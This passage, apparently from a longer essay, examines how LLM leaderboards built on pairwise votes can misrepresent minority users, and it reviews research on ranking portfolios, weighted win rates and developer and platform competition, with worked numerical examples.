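Arena could not run the method on its existing votes. It would have to choose which models to show each user based on that user's earlier answers, and the number of answers it needs from each person would grow with the length of the list. The theory also assumes that users never contradict themselves. A stronger guarantee, which gives larger groups more places on the list, is harder still. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, for one well-known version of this guarantee, nobody could reliably check a list of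 *k* models even if users ranked *k* models at a time.

### Small portfolios of rankings

A leaderboard could also publish several rankings and let users find the one that fits them. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, explored this with 89,193 decisive Arena votes and 19,375 ties, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They report that 72% of the decisive votes cancelled out, meaning that an opposite vote on the same pair of models offset each of them. (The paper's abstract gives the figure as nearly two thirds.)

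A 64–36 split cancels 72% of the votes, because each of the 36 offsets one of the 64. That figure sounds more dramatic than it is. As Moondra and colleagues acknowledge, the votes are anonymous, so we cannot tell how much of the split comes from differing tastes.

The researchers fitted 389 rankings, one to all the votes and the rest to groups defined by language, language family, type of task or a combination of these. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner at least some minimum probability of winning. The overall ranking gave the winner a probability of 70% or more for only about one vote in ten. The researchers then searched for a small portfolio of rankings that together cover most votes. One greedy method picks the ranking that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of the remaining votes, and so on. At a threshold where the overall ranking covered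 21% of votes, five rankings together covered over 96%.

The 96% coverage is weak evidence that users fall into five groups. Two exactly opposite rankings with large enough gaps between models would cover every vote, even if voters had tossed coins, because one of the two always favours the model the voter chose. At one threshold, the greedy method's five rankings came from votes in Thai, creativity prompts in Dutch, maths in Japanese, code in Arabic and specialist knowledge in Romanian. Most of the votes they covered must have come from people writing in other languages. Rankings of 52 models could also be fitted to as few as 50 votes, which can produce extreme scores by chance.

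The evidence that language matters is stronger. Rankings fitted to votes in a single language separated the models much more sharply than rankings fitted to random groups of votes. Grok-4 ranked third overall but last among the 52 models for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa.

Moondra and colleagues also used the rankings to choose sets of models. In their analysis, a model covers a vote if the voter would probably like it at least as much as the model they picked. Their results suggest that near-copies take up top places on real leaderboards. Three of the top five models in the overall ranking were versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adding the second version to the first raised the estimated share of votes covered only from 10.6% to 11.3%. Six models chosen to complement one another covered 39% of votes, compared with 21% for the top six. The exact gain is uncertain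 because the two estimates do not seem to be on the same scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first on both lists but has an estimated coverage of 16% on one and 11% on the other. The method also has to estimate each voter's opinion of dozens of models from a single vote.

### Win rate as a target for developers

Leaderboards influence which models exist as well as which ones people find. Donahue and Raghavan study a developer who divides a fixed total amount of quality among several tasks to maximise a new model's win rate. For each task, users choose between the new model and those already available, and they sometimes pick a worse one. Donahue and Raghavan's β is the amount of noise in these choices, so a high β means near-random choices, the opposite of its meaning in the earlier formulas. In the example below, β is 1, so choice sharpness is also 1.

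Suppose two tasks are equally common and an existing model is worth 5 on each. The table compares a new model that divides its quality evenly between the tasks with one that puts it all into a single task. The first three columns follow Donahue and Raghavan's example, and the last two apply their definitions to it.

| Entrant's total | Value on each task | Entrant's win rate | Entrant's weighted win rate | Users' average value |
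|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 and 4 | 27% | 1.08 | 4.73 |
| 8 | 8 and 0 | 48% | 3.81 | 6.41 |
| 12 | 6 and 6 | 73% | 4.39 | 5.73 |
| 12 | 12 and 0 | 50% | 5.99 | 8.48 |

An entrant with a total of 8 does best by specialising, which is also better for users. With a total of 12, it gets its highest win rate by being slightly better than the existing model at everything, although users would gain far more from a specialist. The turning point is 10, the existing model's total.

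A strong entrant spreads its quality evenly across the two tasks because a win rate can't go above 100%. At a value of 8, it already wins 95% of comparisons on a task, so another four points would add fewer than five percentage points. The same four points would add much more on a task where the contest is close. Users, however, get the full benefit of the extra four points nearly every time. They also lose little when a specialist is useless at the other task, because they can still use the existing model for it.

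The example assumes that a developer can move quality freely from one task to another without diminishing returns, but a real developer can't make a chatbot twice as good at law by neglecting poetry. Donahue and Raghavan get a milder version of the same result when they cap the value of each task. Using published scores for 13 conversational tasks, they imagine an entrant with 120 points to allocate, at most 10 per task, competing against three weak models. The entrant would maximise its win rate by scoring between 6 and 10 on every task, but it would maximise users' value by scoring 10 on twelve tasks and declining to answer on the thirteenth.

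### Weighting wins by value

Donahue and Raghavan propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies a model's chance of being picked by the value it provides:

$$\text{weighted win rate of } a = P(\text{user picks } a)\times v(a)$$

They average this over tasks. In the table, the resulting weighted win rate is higher for the 12-point specialist than for the 12-point generalist, 5.99 against 4.39. More generally, they prove that whenever an entrant is strong enough that evening out its performance across tasks is certain to maximise its win rate, users would be better off if it maximised the weighted win rate instead.

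The weighted win rates of all the models on offer add up to the users' average value, but one model's share of that total can be very different from what it contributes. When users in the running example choose perfectly between A and B, A's weighted win rate is 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and B's is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which add up to 6.6. Withdrawing A would lower the average by only 0.7 points, while withdrawing B would lower it by 2.4. The measure therefore ranks A well above B, even though users would lose more without B.

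The researchers also found a case in which weighting leaves users worse off. One model is worth 74.3 on the first task and 16.45 on the second, and its rival is worth 70.4 and 14.34. Each developer can make a small improvement on one task. If they aim for the highest win rate, both improve their models on the second task. If they aim for the highest weighted win rate, the better model is improved on the first task and the rival on the second, and users gain about 4% less. The rival is worse at both tasks, so improving it mostly draws users away from the better model. The researchers prove that, with two developers, weighting can do worse than plain win rates only if one model is in this position on both tasks being compared.

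To use weighted win rates, a leaderboard would need to ask people to rate the response they picked, perhaps from 1 to 10. This brings back the problem that people use scales differently. Developers would get less credit for serving a group well if its members avoid high ratings.

### Whether competition makes models alike

Donahue and Raghavan's developers differ only in how much quality they have to allocate. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) lets developers differ in which skills, such as coding or mathematics, they find easy to improve. Each developer decides how much to invest in each skill and wants a high win rate with little investment. If developers turn investment into skill in similar ways, there is an equilibrium in which they build similar models. If each has a large enough advantage in a different skill, they can specialise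 even though both want a high win rate. In one example, two developers have opposite strengths. Each gets four times as much from investing in its stronger skill as from investing in the other, and invests only in the stronger one. Whether win rates make models alike therefore depends on how easily a developer can move effort from one skill to another.

Raman and colleagues also examined Arena scores from March 2024 to September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the score gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth by 66%. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. When a developer trailed the leader by 10 points more in one category than in another, its next release tended to gain 4.8 points more in the first.

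But the models did not all develop the same strengths. The researchers measured how well each developer did in each of eight categories, after allowing for its overall level. In 29 of 104 developer-category pairs, the developer scored above its expected level in every quarter or below it in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. These differences grew at first and later shrank. Meanwhile, usage on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, spread over more developers.

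These findings are consistent with a market of many good models that differ somewhat, but they cannot show that leaderboards caused the pattern. The categories are also mostly types of prompt, so a developer's lasting strength in creative writing is weak evidence about whether Polish speakers or people who need plain language have a model that suits them.

*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) adds platforms, such as design apps and cloud services, between developers and users. The platforms decide which companies' models to offer, and users choose among the platforms. Each platform's payoff is the share of users it attracts multiplied by the value they get, which is in effect a weighted win rate.

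In the running example with two platforms, each has a payoff of 2.1 if both offer A. One of them could switch to B, attract all the minority users and get 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so one platform ends up offering A and the other B. Suppose instead that the minority is 20% of users rather than 30%. Two platforms offering A get 2.4 each, while switching to B would bring in only 1.6. Both keep A, and a fifth of users have no suitable model. Average user welfare is 4.8, compared with 6.4 if one platform offered B. Under these assumptions, the minority gets a suitable model only if it makes up more than 27% of users. A third platform would lower that threshold to 20%.

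More competition does not always help. One of Wei and colleagues' examples has two equally large groups of users. The first model is worth 0.90 to one group and 0.35 to the other, and the second is worth 0.85 and 0.80. Two platforms each offer a different model, and each group uses the one it values more, so the average is 0.85. When a third model that does well with both groups becomes available, both platforms adopt it and the average falls to 0.84. In their experiments with image generators, adding platforms raised users' welfare, but never to the highest level the available models allowed.

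Specialists may also choose to serve the largest group. Suppose the two tasks in Donahue and Raghavan's example are two groups, with 70% of users in one and 30% in the other. Entrants arrive one at a time, each with 12 points to allocate, and each maximises its weighted win rate. The first would put all its points into serving the majority. So would the second, because half of the majority's picks are worth more than all of the minority's. The third would serve the minority.

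### When choice does not protect minorities

Offering a suitable model helps users only if they can find it. Suppose A and B are both available, and majority users always pick A, but minority users can't tell which model suits them and pick at random. Average utility is then 5.4, less than the 5.9 from giving everyone B. Minority users would have to pick B at least 71% of the time for offering both models to be better than giving everyone B. A leaderboard with A at the top could make this harder by steering minority users to A, which is useless to them.

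When users choose unreliably, improving a model can harm them, just as adding one can. In Donahue and Raghavan's example, one model is worth 5 and its rival improves from 1 to 4. Users' average value falls from about 4.9 to 4.7 because they pick the rival 27% of the time instead of 2%. The researchers also note that specialisation may stop being desirable when users can consider only a few models.

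A router, which is software that sends each prompt to one of several models, could choose for users. Arena has one called Max. But a router needs information about what each user wants. If it was trained only on pooled votes, it will send the same question from a majority user and a minority user to the same model, most likely A.

Many people just use whatever model comes with their phone or their employer's software. Wei and colleagues give the example of Canva, a design service whose users can generate images without selecting the underlying model. If half of each group keeps the default and everyone else chooses well, average utility is 5.4 when the default is A and 6.25 when it is B. The people who keep the default all get the same model, so all the earlier problems of choosing a single model for everyone apply to them, even if a better one is available elsewhere.

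Choice also doesn't protect people affected by someone else's model. Suppose a new chatbot is willing to write abusive messages, and five of the 100 users gain two points each by switching to it, which raises the total value of the set by 10 points. If each of the five sends messages to ten people, and each recipient loses one point, the recipients lose 50 points in total. These studies of competition count only users' welfare, so all of them would record the new chatbot as an improvement. With a single shared model, the other 95 users could outvote the five, but when people choose for themselves, the five can send abusive messages as long as one available model will write them.
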